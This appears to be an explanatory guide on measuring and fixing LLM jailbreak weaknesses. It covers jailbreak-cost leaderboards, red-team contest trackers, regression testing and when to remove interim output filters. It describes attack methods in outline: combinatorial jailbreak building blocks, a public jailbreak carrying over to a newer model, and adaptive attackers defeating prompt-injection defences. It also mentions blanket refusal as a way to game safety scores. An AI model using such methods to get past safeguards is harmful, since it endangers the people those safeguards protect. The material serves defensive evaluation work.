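If a filter in production suddenly starts blocking less, attackers may have given up, or they may have found a way past it. To tell which, a person or a stronger model has to read a sample of the conversations that the filter let through.

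### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Outside tests give a developer a set of attacks it had no part in choosing. FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard of jailbreak costs is one example.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They first tried each combination on a few harmful requests, and tried it on more only if it worked. To count as universal, a combination had to succeed on at least 75 percent of 72 requests in one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber.

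| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds, because the search found nothing. All the costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would really pay.

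The counts are probably too low. On 600 answers that people had marked, the automatic judge missed 23.6 percent of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that works on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent and fall short of the bar. The judge also didn't check whether the answers were accurate. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which jailbreaks only slightly reduce the most capable models' accuracy, so developers shouldn't count on the losses that *The Jailbreak Tax* measured.

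*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The biggest limit is that the attacks did not adjust to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out methods that do, because they cost too much to run at that scale. This may explain why GPT‑5.6 Sol resisted the attacks here but not those from UK AISI.

One comparison looks much like the worked example. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields the newer model had about as many as before or more. A developer who retested only the biology findings would have concluded that the fix worked, and missed that the protection didn't extend to neighbouring subjects.

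The results soon became outdated because by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT‑6.2 and Google had released Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear, but a developer can change its filters without renaming the model, so even a current model's score may be out of date.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, including those released in November. For biological weapons, a single attempt succeeded 2.9 percent of the time against GPT‑6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent against Gemini 4 Neon. New models don't start with a full set of results, and Astra had 16 results while Neon had eight.

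Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public contests. In the one held in late November, break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT‑6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates depend on who takes part as well as on the model. Only 1,179 of 4,508 participants managed any break, so a contest with more experts would make every model look worse. Prizes help attract experts, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a prize fund of $300,000 for the version that began in October.

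Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. That makes them a held-out set, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells an automated attacker and a filter. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about outside evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

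A cost per jailbreak can't be converted into a break rate per attempt, so the two trackers may rank the same models differently without either being wrong. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on both measures, a problem that Artificial Analysis avoids by counting answers to harmless requests. Neither tracker tests a customer's own product, so the shop could use them to choose a model but not to check whether its output filter detects the toxic mixture.

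### When to reopen the decision

The best fix at the time may be the wrong one a few months later. It helps to write down the conditions for reopening the decision in advance, because a team that has just finished a fix is reluctant to start again. The limits below are invented examples.

| Event | Example of a limit | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Variants keep returning | Three findings with the same weakness in three months | Retrain on the whole class |
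| False positives exceed a limit | The filter blocks more than 1 percent of harmless requests | Retrain the filter, or fine-tune the model so that the filter can be looser |
| The model gains capabilities or tools | A new version, or permission to place orders | Judge the severity again and repeat the attacks |
| The technique becomes public | A working copy appears on a forum | Recalculate the expected harm and tighten the filter the same day |

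If a filter starts missing more attacks, the cost rule can favor adding retraining. In the 180-day example, adding the fine-tune to the filter was worth the money only above $50,000 of harm a day. Suppose new variants raise the filter's miss rate from 10 to 30 percent. If the filter and the fine-tune still fail independently, the fine-tune would cut the remaining harm from 30 to 6 percent and pay for itself above about $17,000 of harm a day.

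Publication of the technique can also justify the fine-tune, since ten times as many attackers would mean roughly ten times the harm.

If a prompt fix keeps failing, a filter may be worth trying before retraining. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences meant to keep a model from leaking secrets against an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output check written in ordinary software let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are easier to filter than recommendations of the shop's two products, though, because software can search for a secret's exact text, while a model can word a recommendation in many ways.

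### Regression tests

A regression test checks that an old fault hasn't come back. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes how testers first search freely for failures, then turn selected successful attacks into reproducible tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every new deployment pass the full collection of tests before release.

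FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro's predecessor worked on DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro without modification. Across the dangerous subjects FAR.AI tested, attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time. A single regression test using that jailbreak would have exposed the fault before release.

If a permanent test uses only the old prompt, developers will end up fixing that prompt and little else. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each jailbreak into a reusable template that can produce new variants for every run. The test also needs a realistic pass mark. If a developer tests 500 past findings 20 times each, and every fault still occurs once in 1,000 answers, a full run will produce about ten failures. Requiring zero failures would therefore block almost every release. A better rule might allow an occasional rude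 poem but stop the release after one detailed answer about a weapon.

The shop should run its tests on a schedule, even when it has changed nothing, because its host might have changed something. In *Test Before You Deploy*, code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed a security test one day and failed it the next. The paper lists an unannounced change at the host as the suspected cause, though ordinary variation between answers could also explain a single failure.

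### Removing an interim filter

An interim fix can perform as well as the lasting one on the attacks it was built for. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) attached a small set of extra weights to a Gemma model and cut the success of known jailbreaks from 100 percent to zero on 100 test requests, the same result as an improved version of the model. Good results from testing a new model with the interim fix still in place are therefore no evidence that the model is safe without it.

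Before removing a filter, the developer should test the retrained model with the filter off, using held-out variants and informed testers. If the model passes, the developer can run the filter in shadow mode for a few weeks. Anything dangerous it flags is a failure of the new model. Changing the weights and removing the filter on separate days makes it easier to tell which change caused a new problem. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, the filter should stay as a second safeguard however well the model does.

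For ordinary harms, the decision is a comparison of costs. Suppose the shop's host releases a retrained model that gives 3,000 clean answers with the shop's filter off. The failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, or two dangerous answers a month. On the earlier assumptions, that rate would cause about $130 of harm a day. The filter costs $7 a day in lost sales, so the shop should keep it.
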